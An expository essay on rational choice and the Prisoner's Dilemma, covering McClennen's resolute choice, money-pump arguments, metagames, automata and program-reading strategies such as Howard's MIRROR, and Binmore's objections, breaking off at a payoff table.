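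She starts with the safe ticket, and the dealer offers to swap it for the risky one if she pays $1. If she is naive, she pays. If the ball is red, the dealer offers to swap it back for another $1, and she pays again. She ends up with $2,398 instead of the $2,400 she would have had by doing nothing. If the ball isn't red, she has lost $1 without gaining anything.

A sophisticated chooser foresees the second exchange and refuses the first. She loses no money, but she keeps the ticket she likes less. A resolute chooser pays $1 for the risky ticket and keeps it when the red ball comes up. She pays only once and has the ticket she wanted, but she has turned down a certain $2,400 and has a 1 in 34 chance of ending up with nothing.

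The dealer can also get money out of the sophisticated chooser, using a general scheme from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). She starts with the risky ticket. If the ball is red, the dealer will offer to exchange it for the safe one at no charge, but for $1 now he will promise not to make that offer. She knows that she would accept the exchange, so keeping her $1 would in effect leave her with the safe ticket. If she prefers the risky ticket by more than $1, she pays. She could have kept the risky ticket for nothing by refusing both offers, as a resolute chooser does.

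### When Column moves second

McClennen applied the same idea to two players in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Resolute Choice* (1985), which Yudkowsky later cited. Row moves first and plays either D or No-D. Column sees the move and then chooses between two replies. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Column's first reply | Column's second reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays No-D** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
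| **Row plays D** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column's second reply always gives her 1 more than her first. If she always chooses it, Row gets 1 by playing No-D and 2 by playing D, so he plays D and both get 2. Backward induction, the method underlying Selten's test, reaches this result by working back from the last move.

Both players would prefer the outcome that gives Row 4 and Column 3. Row has no reason to cheat, since No-D is his best move if he expects the first reply. The only obstacle is that once Row has played No-D, Column would prefer a different reply that gives her 4. A sophisticated Column might pay for a device that forces her to give the first reply. If it costs 0.2, she ends up with 2.8. A resolute Column whom Row trusts needs no device, so she gets 3.

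Row doesn't have to trust Column very much. If he thinks she will keep to the plan with probability k, No-D is worth 4k + (1 − k) to him, which is more than 2 when k is above 1/3. But Column gains nothing from being resolute if Row's trust falls below that level, and she would get 4 if he mistakenly thought she was resolute. McClennen's argument therefore depends, like Gauthier's, on people being able to tell who will keep their word.

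### The condition that McClennen gave up

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) compared the three ways of choosing by asking which of three plausible conditions each of them breaks. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, sets out the conditions as follows:

- *Dynamic consistency*: if a plan is acceptable at the start, what remains of it stays acceptable later, unless the agent learns something unforeseen.
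- *Normal-form and extensive-form coincidence*: the agent aims for the same outcome whether she settles everything in one choice or chooses step by step.
- *Separability*: at each step, the agent judges what remains of a plan as if it were a new problem starting there.

Hammond's potential addict can't satisfy all three conditions. If he could settle everything in one choice, he would try the drug and then stop, so the second condition requires him to aim for that. Once he has started, separability requires him to continue, so his original plan is no longer acceptable.

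| | What Ulysses does | What the potential addict does | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | Sails up unbound and dies | Becomes addicted | Dynamic consistency |
| **Sophisticated** | Has his crew tie him up | Never starts | Normal-form and extensive-form coincidence |
| **Resolute** | Listens and steers past | Tries the drug and stops | Separability |

McClennen gave up separability, which also allowed him to reject the independence axiom. Hammond had argued in 1988 that anyone who violates the axiom will sometimes carry out a plan that is worse, by her own standards, than another she could have followed. Lotito explains in *Resolute Choice in interaction* that McClennen derived the axiom from separability together with his other conditions. An agent who drops separability can therefore keep Allais's preferences without falling into the dealer's traps.

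McClennen dropped separability for a pragmatic reason. He held that something counts as a principle of rational choice only if people who violate it pursue their own goals less effectively than they could have. Defenders of expected utility theory already argued this way when they objected that people with Allais's preferences lose money. McClennen turned the argument against sophisticated choice. A sophisticated Column gets 2 or 2.8 when she could have had 3, which she herself prefers, so she fails by her own standards. McClennen thought that predicting one's own later choices and planning around them as if they were someone else's looks like admitting weakness of will.

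He did not claim that an agent could carry out every plan. He pictured the agent as a series of selves, each with its own preferences, who can cooperate when resoluteness makes both the earlier and the later ones better off. It does so in Column's case, because even the Column who is about to reply is better off with 3 than with the 2 she would have got if Row hadn't trusted her. It also does so in the second version of the ticket example, where the resolute chooser keeps the $1 that the sophisticated one pays.

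But the first version of the ticket example fails this test. If the agent had kept the safe ticket, she would now have $2,400 for certain, which she prefers to the risky ticket. Her later self therefore gains nothing from the plan and has no reason to cooperate. She could also abandon the plan under Gauthier's 1994 test, which compares keeping a commitment with never having made it. So McClennen's account explains why she might refuse to pay for precommitment, but it explains much less convincingly why she would refuse to pay the second dollar.

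### Resolute choice and constrained maximization

In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), McClennen compared his theory with Gauthier's. A resolute Column, like a constrained maximizer, gains because of how others treat her. Both theories appeal to each person's own interests, not the group's. *Shall We Be Resolute?* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2009) treats the two theories as a single proposal to replace the standard form of rationality with a constrained one.

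McClennen, however, thought "constrained maximizer" might be a misleading name for his agent, because she never acts against the preferences she has when she chooses. He distinguished preferences for outcomes, considered apart from how they came about, from preferences for actions. Comparing outcomes alone, Column prefers 4 to 3. But she also knows that she is partway through a plan that Row has relied on, and she most prefers the action that completes it, so she takes it.

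McClennen's account is closer to one of the two that MacIntosh found in Gauthier's book, the one in which the agent acquires a new preference for cooperating. One complaint about such an agent is that she is no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. McClennen tried to avoid this complaint by leaving her preferences for outcomes unchanged. This works only if preferences for actions can differ from preferences for the outcomes they lead to. Many economists would deny that the two can differ, because they infer preferences from what people choose.

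Gauthier also had a principle for dividing the gains from cooperation, which McClennen's theory lacks. In some of the three-move games Lotito studies, where two players take turns, two outcomes are better for both players than the result of backward induction. Resolute players would then know that they should do better, but not which of the two outcomes to aim for. Lotito suggests adding a theory of bargaining.

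### Is there still a reason to follow the plan?

Bradley and Stefánsson write in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that most decision theorists think rationality requires sophisticated choice. Their main objection to McClennen is the one Kavka made about drinking the toxin. Once Row has played No-D, Column has already received everything her resoluteness could earn her. Giving the first reply now lowers her payoff by 1 and brings her nothing, so she seems to have no reason left to follow the plan.

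McClennen answers that this objection assumes separability. The plan looks pointless only if Column treats her reply as a new problem. He disputes that she should, and agents who do get 2 instead of 3. Column can also point out that the plan still serves her, since without it she would not now be choosing between 3 and 4.

Gustafsson finds this last argument persuasive only at the time the agent adopts the plan. The alternative then is having no plan, which is worse, but later the alternative is deviating from the plan, which is better. He distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments, which aim to show that certain preferences are irrational because people who have them will pay for what they could have kept for free. If an agent follows the plan while preferring, all things considered, to deviate, he thinks she is irrational. If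 adopting the plan makes her unable to deviate, she has in effect bound herself in advance, which is an option the original problem didn't include.

The agent might instead change her preferences when she adopts the plan, and Gustafsson finds this version in McClennen's work. He replies that if someone has to give up Allais's preferences to avoid losing money, the money-pump argument has succeeded. This is a good reply to someone defending those preferences, but it has less force in Column's case. Nobody thinks it irrational to prefer 4 to 3, yet Column does worse than she could have.

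Gustafsson also attributes to McClennen another version, in which the agent cares about whether she keeps to her plans. He objects that merely having made a plan gives her no reason to care about it later. The money she could have saved by choosing differently is a sunk cost, and a rational agent ignores sunk costs.

The economist Mark Machina gave an example in 1989 in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. The coin favours Abigail. If the mother looked only at what lay ahead, she would want to toss again. Instead she gives Abigail the treat, which seems perfectly rational. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to her without one. Once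 the description of the outcomes includes fairness, the example no longer counts against separability. If McClennen described Column's outcomes in the same way, as keeping or breaking faith with Row, Column would be keeping to the plan because she valued good faith, and McClennen wanted an argument for people who don't.

Verbeek discusses a different objection, from the philosopher David Velleman. McClennen selects the method of choosing that is most successful. Velleman objects that selecting a method is itself a choice, which a rational person would have to make by the correct method, so McClennen assumes an answer to the question he is trying to settle. Kagan's objection to Gauthier was similar. Verbeek concludes that success counts in favour of a method but does not prove it rational, and that each of the three methods can be right in some circumstances.

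Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, asks whether people are psychologically capable of resolute choice. He sees some reason for optimism, since a person's earlier and later selves are parts of one mind and can't bluff or betray each other as players in a game can. But a later self may not care about possibilities that have already passed. Jaffray proposes a procedure in which each self accepts a plan only if it is worse than that self's best available option by no more than a fixed amount. If the selves aren't flexible enough, no plan is acceptable to all of them.

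Adrian Piper, in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, argues that resolute choice can be justified even when it doesn't maximize the agent's utility, a conclusion McClennen resisted. She also points to a note in his 1990 book in which he allows that an agent might consider what she *would* have resolved to do earlier if she had thought about it, even if she never resolved anything. This comes close to Wei Dai's UDT, in which the best policy is binding whether or not the agent ever adopted it.

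Philosophers are still developing the money-pump arguments that McClennen was trying to answer. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) give a new one against preferring bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, a preference that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. Unlike many such arguments, theirs does not need the assumption that a rational agent expects to choose rationally in future even after making an irrational choice. McClennen's objection to backward induction is different, since his resolute chooser can trust herself to choose rationally later and still deny that a rational choice depends only on what lies ahead.

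## Players as machines, 1971 to 1992

McClennen and Gauthier both had to assume that people can predict fairly well what others will do. From the 1970s on, several game theorists replaced the player with a rule or a computer program. This let them state exactly what one player knows about another, and some found that programs that can read each other can cooperate even in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

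### Metagames

J. V. Howard notes that the other solution Rapoport later supported came from the game theorist Nigel Howard, who set it out in his book *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971).

Nigel Howard imagined that one player could choose after learning the other's strategy. In *'General' Metagames* he calls the resulting game a first-level metagame. If Column is the player who learns, she chooses a policy that specifies one move if Row cooperates and one if he defects. She can always cooperate, always defect, copy Row, or do the opposite of Row.

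This is not yet enough to support cooperation. If Column copies Row, he does best by cooperating. But if Row is cooperating, Column can raise her payoff from 3 to 5 by switching to the policy of always defecting. Nigel Howard therefore added another level, at which Row learns Column's policy before he moves. Row then has 16 possible rules, since he can answer each of the four policies with either move. Suppose his rule is to cooperate if Column's policy is to copy him, and otherwise to defect:

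| Column's policy | Row's move | Column's move | Payoffs (Row, Column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | Defect | Cooperate | 5, 0 |
| **Always defect** | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| **Copy Row** | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 |
| **Do the opposite** | Defect | Cooperate | 5, 0 |

Column does best by copying. Against a copier, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he has no reason to change his rule either. Row's rule and Column's policy therefore form an equilibrium in which both players cooperate. Of the 64 combinations of rule and policy, only two others are equilibria. Both players also cooperate in one of them, and both always defect in the other.

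Row can write down a conditional rule without knowing what Column will do, but to follow it he has to find out Column's policy, and in the one-shot game nobody tells him. He just picks a move, and defection still dominates. Nigel Howard's *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames* (1976) describes the solution as "descriptive, not normative", so the solution may explain why cooperation is stable where it occurs, but it gives Row no reason to start cooperating.

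### Machines that cannot count to the last round

In the 1980s, other theorists studied the repeated game with players whose computing power is limited. The standard argument that players will defect throughout if they know which round is the last assumes that they can carry out any strategy, however complicated. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman points out that this is a strong assumption, since just writing down the number of strategies available in a hundred-round game would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

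The usual model of a limited player is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. A machine that cooperates until the opponent defects, and then defects forever, needs only two states.

Suppose two of these two-state machines play T rounds for the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Either player would gain by substituting a machine that cooperates until the last round and then defects. But as long as the opponent keeps cooperating, this machine receives the same input every round, so it can count rounds only by moving to a new state each time, which takes T states. A smaller machine has to defect earlier or not at all. Defecting in the next-to-last round yields 5 and then 1, which is no better than 3 and 3, and defecting earlier is worse. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium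 if both players are limited to fewer than T states.

Neyman proved a much stronger result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). It covers games in which both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, where T is the number of rounds and k is any whole number. If T is large enough for the chosen k, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation. For a million rounds and k = 3, the range would be 100 to 10^18 states, provided a million rounds is enough for the theorem to apply.

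Cooperation survives even when the machines have far more states than they need to count the rounds. In the equilibrium, the players use their first few moves to send each other random coded messages, and each must confirm the message it gets. If either fails to, both defect from then on. Handling every possible message takes so many states that a machine has none left for counting. It could free some by ignoring a few messages, but it would then risk losing cooperation for nearly the whole game for the sake of gaining 2 in the last round.

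This equilibrium is fragile, since one garbled move in the opening exchange would end cooperation. It also disappears if the machines are large enough. Neyman shows that once the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, the equilibria are those of the ordinary game, so both players defect throughout. People can easily count to a hundred, so an inability to count is probably not why they cooperate in hundred-round games.

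*On Play by Means of Computing Machines* (Megiddo and Wigderson, 1986) replaced the automaton with a *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a finite program and an unlimited tape for memory. This allows strategies that no finite automaton can carry out. *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines* gives the example of defecting if and only if the opponent has so far defected more often than it has cooperated. Megiddo and Wigderson limited the number of states in the program. A Turing machine can keep a running count on its tape, so it doesn't need a separate state for every round. Its program must still encode the number at which to stop counting, but even one million takes only 20 binary digits. The limit on states therefore has to be much tighter than in Neyman's model to prevent a last-round defection.

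### When threats cost something to keep

Limits on computation do not always help cooperation. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a game with no last round, in which cooperation is normally easy to sustain. Requiring the players to use finite automata does not change this by itself. But Rubinstein also assumed that players care first about their average payoff and then, if two machines would earn the same, prefer the one with fewer states.

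If players prefer the machine with fewer states when payoffs are equal, permanent mutual cooperation is no longer a solution. When both use the machine that punishes any defection forever, neither machine ever enters its punishing state, so each player can drop that state and get the same payoff. But the remaining machine always cooperates, and the best reply to it is to defect.

The players could try to keep the punishing state in use by having both machines defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards. This is a Nash equilibrium, but Rubinstein required each machine to remain the best choice at every later stage. After the first round the machines no longer use the punishing state, so the players would drop it.

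Apart from permanent defection, the remaining solutions have the players eventually take turns exploiting each other. In Rubinstein's version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the victim loses 1. Players who alternate average 1 each. When it is a machine's turn to defect, it keeps defecting until its opponent cooperates. The same state also punishes an opponent who refuses to give way, so no state goes unused. Rubinstein compared the loss of unused threats to the decay of institutions and human abilities that people don't exercise regularly.

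All these models depend on repetition, because a single round leaves nothing to count and no later round in which to punish anyone. The machines also have no information about each other's design beyond the moves they observe.

### Can a machine predict its opponent?

The economist Ken Binmore, later a severe critic of cooperation in the one-shot dilemma, was dissatisfied with what game theorists meant by "rational". In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), he remarked that he could easily name at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium. In the second part, published in 1988, he examined what modeling rational players as computing machines would involve. He pictured them with their *Gödel numbers* written on their foreheads. A program's Gödel number is a code from which anyone can recover its full text, so each player can see exactly how the other works.

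It might seem that a rational player could then read the opponent's program, work out what it will do, and choose the best reply. But no machine can do this for every opponent. Suppose that a machine P could always predict correctly what an opponent will do after reading P's text. Someone could then build a machine M that does the following:

1. It reads P's text.
2. It runs P on M's own text, to find out what P predicts that M will do.
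3. It does the opposite.

M defects if P predicts cooperation and cooperates if P predicts defection, so any prediction P makes is wrong. If P never reaches an answer, neither does M, and P has failed to predict anything. P is therefore not the perfect predictor it was supposed to be. Alan Turing used this method, called a *diagonal argument*, to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever finish running.

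A machine can still predict some opponents by simulating their programs, and it will get the right answer whenever the simulation ends. But if two programs simulate each other, neither will ever finish. A theorist then has to decide what a player does if its program never gives an answer.

Sometimes that decision lets a simulating program succeed. Suppose that two friends want only to spend the evening in the same place, and each goes to the café if their program fails to answer. A program that simulates the friend's program and copies its choice will always bring them together. If the simulation ends, both programs choose the same place, and if it doesn't, both friends go to the café. But if the friends had different defaults, an endless simulation would leave them in different places.

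Canning (1992) made this kind of restriction systematic in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*. He showed that two players whose algorithms are common knowledge can act rationally if the game belongs to a natural class of solvable games and the opponent's algorithm is also rational. Rational play is possible for many other sets of games and opponents, but each set needs its own algorithm, and none is rational for all of them.

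None of this gives a player a reason to cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Defection is the best reply to either move, so a player who wants the best reply doesn't need to predict the opponent's move. Canning's rational players reach a Nash equilibrium, which in the dilemma means mutual defection. Reading the opponent's program helps only if a player makes its move depend on the program itself, not just on a prediction of what the program will do.

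### A program that recognizes itself

J. V. Howard, of the London School of Economics, imagined a tournament between programs, with several copies of each program and every player meeting every other player once. The players are masked, so nobody can recognize an individual from an earlier game, but each program receives the full text of its opponent's program before it moves. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

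Howard's candidate was a program he called MIRROR, which cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Suppose the tournament has five MIRRORs and five programs that always defect. A defector gets 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A MIRROR gets 2 from each of the other four MIRRORs and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

It is not obvious that MIRROR could exist. To compare the opponent's text with its own, it seems to need a complete copy of itself inside it. That copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Howard avoided the regress with a standard method from mathematical logic. Let A be a set of instructions. The program consists of A followed by A again in quotation marks, so its stored text is only half of it. The instructions tell the program to

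1. check that the opponent's text begins with exactly the words in the program's own quotation marks;
2. check that the rest of the opponent's text is those same words again, this time in quotation marks.

If both checks succeed, the opponent also consists of A followed by A in quotation marks, so it is the same program. The program uses the quoted words twice, once to check the opponent's instructions and once to check its quotation. Howard also wrote a 37-line version in BASIC. Its first 18 lines are instructions, the next 18 hold the same instructions as data, and the last marks the end. This version compares its data first with the opponent's instructions and then with the opponent's data. The machine M in the diagonal argument can obtain its own text by the same method.

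As his paper was about to be printed, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had already proved the result and applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma in an unpublished article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions* (1984). J. Graaskamp's entry in Axelrod's tournament for the *repeated* game had also been designed to recognize a copy of itself, but it had to do so from the opponent's first 56 moves.

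MIRROR behaves much like a constrained maximizer with perfect judgement. In a tournament of N players, n of them MIRRORs and the rest unconditional defectors, each MIRROR scores N + n − 2 and each defector scores N − 1, so MIRRORs score higher whenever there are at least two of them. Gauthier's constrained maximizers need a minimum share of the population because straight maximizers sometimes fool them. Nothing can fool MIRROR, since any program with MIRROR's text is MIRROR. Holly Smith found another difficulty in Gauthier's theory, which is that two players may each wait for the other to cooperate. MIRROR avoids this because it checks the opponent's text rather than its move.

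### What Howard owed to the argument from symmetry

Howard credited Rapoport with the argument from symmetry and described Hofstadter's 1983 column as a recent statement of it. He took the idea of games played by programs from Axelrod, and the idea of recognizing types of player from Binmore's example of players with numbered foreheads. He thought his tournament made Rapoport's "strange argument" completely clear. He preferred not to discuss free will or backwards causation, and he did not assume that any of the programs was rational.

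Howard's result supports a weaker conclusion than Hofstadter's, however. Superrational players cooperate even though neither can influence the other. In Howard's tournament, each program reads the other before it moves, so one programmer's choice can influence the other's program. If my opponent has submitted MIRROR and I submit anything else, my choice *causes* MIRROR to defect, and I get at most 1 instead of 2. A programmer who follows CDT would therefore submit MIRROR too. The dominance argument still applies to moves but not to the choice of a program, a distinction that Moshe Tennenholtz later built into the definition of program equilibrium.

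Another possible objection is that two copies of the same program are one player, who faces no dilemma. Howard answered that a more elaborate program could check only the subroutine its opponent uses to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programs could then cooperate in this game even if they had different memories and behaved differently everywhere else. He also noted that one could write two programs that recognize each other but not copies of themselves, so that each cooperates only with the other.

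Howard compared the shared subroutine to a gene. Biologists had considered a hypothetical gene that gives its carriers both a visible label, such as a green beard, and a tendency to help others with the label. A mutant with the beard but without the tendency to help would exploit them. MIRROR doesn't have this weakness, because the label it checks for is the program itself. Howard doubted, however, that any organism can read another's genes directly.

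### Fast programs and slow ones

Howard next supposed that all programs have the same limited time to compute, but some run on faster computers. A fast program can then simulate a slow one completely and predict its move. One possible strategy is to play the same move. Howard called this TAT-FOR-TAT, after tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's *previous* move and had won Axelrod's tournaments.

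A slow program that meets the fast program TAT-FOR-TAT faces Newcomb's problem, with TAT-FOR-TAT as the predictor. If the slow program cooperates, TAT-FOR-TAT will have predicted this and will cooperate too, so both get 2. If the slow program defects, both get 1. Howard concluded that the slow program should cooperate despite the dominance argument.

He imagined that the programmers of the slow machines know the fast program's text and store a copy of it in their own programs. Each slow program cooperates with any player that matches the stored copy and with its own type, and defects against everyone else. Suppose there are three fast players and two types of slow program, with three copies of each type. A slow player gets 2 from each of the three fast players, 2 from each of the two other copies of its own program, and 1 from each of the three slow players of the other type, for a total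 of 13. If the fast program also recognizes itself, each fast player gets 2 in all eight of its games, for a total of 16.

As J. V. Howard noted, TAT-FOR-TAT is a strategy from Nigel Howard's first-level metagame, in which Column copies Row. That level has no cooperative equilibrium, because Column would do better to defect once Row was cooperating. The slow programs prevent this by checking the fast program's text and defecting if it doesn't match, so they would defect against a version rewritten to exploit them. Row does the same at the second level, where he learns Column's policy before he moves.

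A program could simulate its opponent for N steps, copy the predicted move if the simulation ended in time, and otherwise defect. Some other program with a larger N can always forecast that program's moves, so the advantage of speed has no upper limit. Howard wrote that there would be "no godlike program superior to all others".

### One extra space

MIRROR's protection against cheats also makes it defect needlessly. Howard pointed out that anyone could insert a few extra spaces in one of its lines, change the stored data to match, and have another program that recognizes itself. The two programs would work in the same way but defect against each other. If ten MIRRORs share one text, each scores 18. If five of them have the extra spaces, each scores 13. Howard said that hostility over minute differences is "scarcely unknown in the real world", and that he didn't know how to cooperate more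 widely without being open to exploitation. Comparing only subroutines reduces the problem, but an extra space in the subroutine would still cause it.

The economist Mikio Nakayama later found a partial repair in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. His programs cooperate with their *kin*, meaning any program that shares an ancestor with them. A program's descendants might, for instance, be all the versions someone could make by adding redundant instructions to it. He requires that a fixed procedure can always determine whether one program descends from another, and that a descendant never has a lower code number than its ancestor. Testing whether two programs are kin then requires checking only the finitely many possible ancestors whose code numbers are no higher than either of theirs.

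The recursion theorem guarantees that a program exists that applies this test to itself and its opponent, cooperates with its kin, and defects against everyone else. All its kin follow the same rule, so the cooperation is mutual. In Nakayama's version of the game, each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection. An outsider gets at most 1 against any member of the family, while members get 3 with each other, so outsiders can't invade.

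No program can recognize and cooperate with every program that *behaves* in the right way, whatever its ancestry, because Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same output. A family that a program can reliably recognize must therefore leave out some programs that behave exactly as its members do. Nakayama shows that such an outsider cooperates with every member of the family, just as a member would, but the members all defect against it because it is not kin to them. It also defects against its own copies. For the same reason, no program can cooperate with all the kin-recognizers of every family and defect against everyone else.

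## Why orthodox game theorists rejected both ideas, 1987 to the present

J. V. Howard's MIRROR cooperates in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma because it reads its opponent's program before it moves. An orthodox game theorist would reply that MIRROR's programmer is playing a different and larger game, in which the moves are programs. Ken Binmore, who had pictured rational players with code numbers on their foreheads, made some version of this reply to nearly every argument for cooperating in the one-shot game. He argued against Gauthier in *Social Contract II* (1988) and *Bargaining and Morality* (1993), and against a wider range of opponents in *Playing Fair* (1994), the first volume of *Game Theory and the Social Contract*. He stated the case most plainly in *Game Theory* (2007), a short introduction for general readers.

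Binmore doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma is a paradox. He writes that rational players don't cooperate in it because the conditions for rational cooperation are absent, and that this needs no more explaining than why people drown when thrown into Lake Michigan with their feet in concrete. He thinks people cooperate in real life because they mostly play repeated games, in which others can punish them for defecting.

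### What the payoffs already include

In Binmore's version of the dilemma, Alice and Bob each have a pot of money. Playing dove means giving the other player $2 from the pot, and playing hawk means pocketing $1 from it. If they care only about money, the payoffs are as follows, with Alice's first:

| | Bob plays dove | Bob plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays dove** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice plays hawk** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

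Hawk pays Alice $1 more whatever Bob does. A common protest is that a decent person would also think about Bob. Binmore answers that the payoffs must already take this into account. He relies on the theory of *revealed preference*, which treats utilities as a record of what someone would choose. To fill in Alice's payoffs, the theorist asks two questions:

1. What would Alice do if she knew that Bob had played dove?
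2. What would she do if she knew that he had played hawk?

If she would play hawk whichever move she knew Bob had made, hawk gets the larger number in both columns. She would therefore also play hawk without knowing his move. If she would answer dove with dove, perhaps out of loyalty, the numbers in the table were wrong and she was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma. On this view, no rational player can cooperate in one. Binmore accepts that this makes his conclusion a tautology, but says that 2 + 2 = 4 is one too. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes a 1998 footnote in which Binmore blames the whole dispute on "the simplest of misunderstandings".

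The argument works well against people who cooperate because they would feel bad about cheating. It also seems to apply to Gauthier's constrained maximizer. She cooperates even when she is certain that her partner will cooperate, so by Binmore's first question she isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Binmore's argument from revealed preference doesn't show that a follower of EDT is inconsistent. If she knew for certain what Bob had done, she would play hawk in either case, because her choice would then be no further evidence about his. So her payoffs are exactly those in the table. But if she doesn't know what Bob will do, and thinks he is very likely to match her, she plays dove. Binmore would call her inconsistent, but to show this he needs the further premise that someone who would play hawk after learning Bob's choice, whatever it was, should also play hawk before learning it. People who accept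 dominance reasoning find this premise obvious. Defenders of the argument from symmetry deny it when one player's choice is evidence about the other's, and revealed preference can't settle that disagreement.

Lehtinen agrees with Binmore that the players should defect, because he finds the argument from dominance compelling, but he denies that revealed preference supports it. An observer sees only the moves people make, and so learns nothing about how they rank the outcomes they avoid. The players also never get to choose freely among all four outcomes. Asking what Alice would do if she already knew Bob's move turns a two-player game into a one-person decision. Binmore insists that a theorist mustn't alter a game while analysing it, but Lehtinen thinks Binmore does so here. If such questions are allowed, one could equally ask Alice and Bob to choose between both playing dove and both playing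 hawk, and they would choose for both to play dove.

In 2016 Sugden defended Gauthier's theory against the charge of inconsistency by arguing that payoffs record only what people choose when no other rational player is involved. Binmore himself describes payoffs in nearly the same way in his introduction. Suppose a machine offers a constrained maximizer $3 or $2, and she takes the $3. That choice fixes her payoffs, but it doesn't settle whether she should go for the $3 when getting it means letting down a partner in a joint plan. Gauthier's answer to that second question may be wrong, but it is consistent with her payoffs.

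### The fallacy of the twins

Binmore calls the argument from symmetry the *fallacy of the twins*. He accepts that rational players will make the same move. In 1988 he called it attractive to suppose that no rational person expects another to do what he wouldn't do himself in identical circumstances. But he objects that the argument requires Bob to copy Alice whatever she does. One of the two moves is irrational, so if Alice made it, Bob, being rational, wouldn't copy her.

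This argument seems right about two ideal reasoners working separately. Their answers match because both are correct, just as Hofstadter's schoolchildren both get 39, and if one makes a mistake, there is no reason to expect the other to make one too. It fails for an exact copy of Alice, which would repeat all of her reasoning, including any mistakes.

For cases like that, Binmore also argues that copies are really one player. He grants that the argument would be correct for genetically identical twins if the question were which inherited behaviour best promotes their fitness, but says the game would then have only one player. If players are merely similar but their choices are correlated at all, he argues, they aren't choosing independently and so aren't playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Correlated *information* wouldn't justify playing dove either, since dove is still dominated whatever the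 players learn about other matters.

However, "independently" can mean two things. Lewis's two prisoners are causally independent, because neither can influence the other, but they are not probabilistically independent, because each one's choice is strong evidence about the other's. If the Prisoner's Dilemma requires both kinds of independence, then Lewis's prisoners are not in one, but they still have to decide what to do. An orthodox theorist also can't recast their problem as a larger game, because neither prisoner reads the other or commits to anything beforehand.

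Binmore's case is stronger on voting, to which Hofstadter had applied his argument. In Binmore's example, a state has a million voters, 5% of them undecided, and one candidate can expect to win by just 500 votes. He calculates that one person's vote would change the result about once in 8,000 years, even if an election this close happened every four years. Pundits reply that a voter should count the votes of everyone who thinks as she does, but those people won't stay at home because she does. Since she resembles them only loosely, her choice is weak evidence about theirs, so even a follower of EDT might have little reason to count many votes besides her own.

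Binmore also noticed an appeal to symmetry in Gauthier's theory of bargaining. Gauthier had defended minimax relative concession by saying that bargainers can't expect a rational person to make a concession they wouldn't make themselves. This is plausible if the two bargainers are in identical positions, but Gauthier applied it to people in different positions. Their concessions are equal only when measured by his own formula, and Binmore could find no argument for using it.

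### The Film Star Game

The *transparent disposition fallacy* is Binmore's name for arguments like Gauthier's. It has two assumptions, and he doubts both:

- rational people have the willpower to commit themselves in advance to playing a certain way;
- other people can read them well enough to know when they have done so.

In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) says that both Gauthier and Robert Frank make the second assumption, and that Charles Darwin had already considered and rejected it in his book on the expression of emotions. Newspapers often report successful deceit. Binmore remarks elsewhere that if faces revealed what people really thought, actors would be out of a job and nobody could play poker.

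He had written of the first assumption in 1988 that "to announce a commitment is not to make a commitment". He agreed that better societies would be possible if people could bind themselves. But some mechanism has to bind them, and a theorist who leaves it out has assumed what needed explaining. Without one, people can keep only the agreements that everyone has an interest in keeping at each stage.

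Binmore then supposes that both assumptions are true. Alice and Bob each choose one of two visible dispositions, which he names after film stars. A JOHN always plays hawk. A CLINT plays dove if the other player is also a CLINT, and otherwise plays hawk. Two CLINTs get 2 each, and every other pair gets 1 each, so CLINT is never worse than JOHN and sometimes better. But Alice and Bob are now playing a different game, the Film Star Game, and this proves only that it is rational to choose CLINT in that game. It is still irrational to play dove in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

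Gauthier assumed only that people are translucent, and Binmore's method can handle that too. Suppose that two CLINTs recognize each other and cooperate with probability 0.8, and that a JOHN fools a CLINT with probability 0.2. In all other cases both play hawk. The expected payoffs are then:

| | Bob is a CLINT | Bob is a JOHN |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is a CLINT** | 1.8, 1.8 | 0.8, 1.4 |
| **Alice is a JOHN** | 1.4, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

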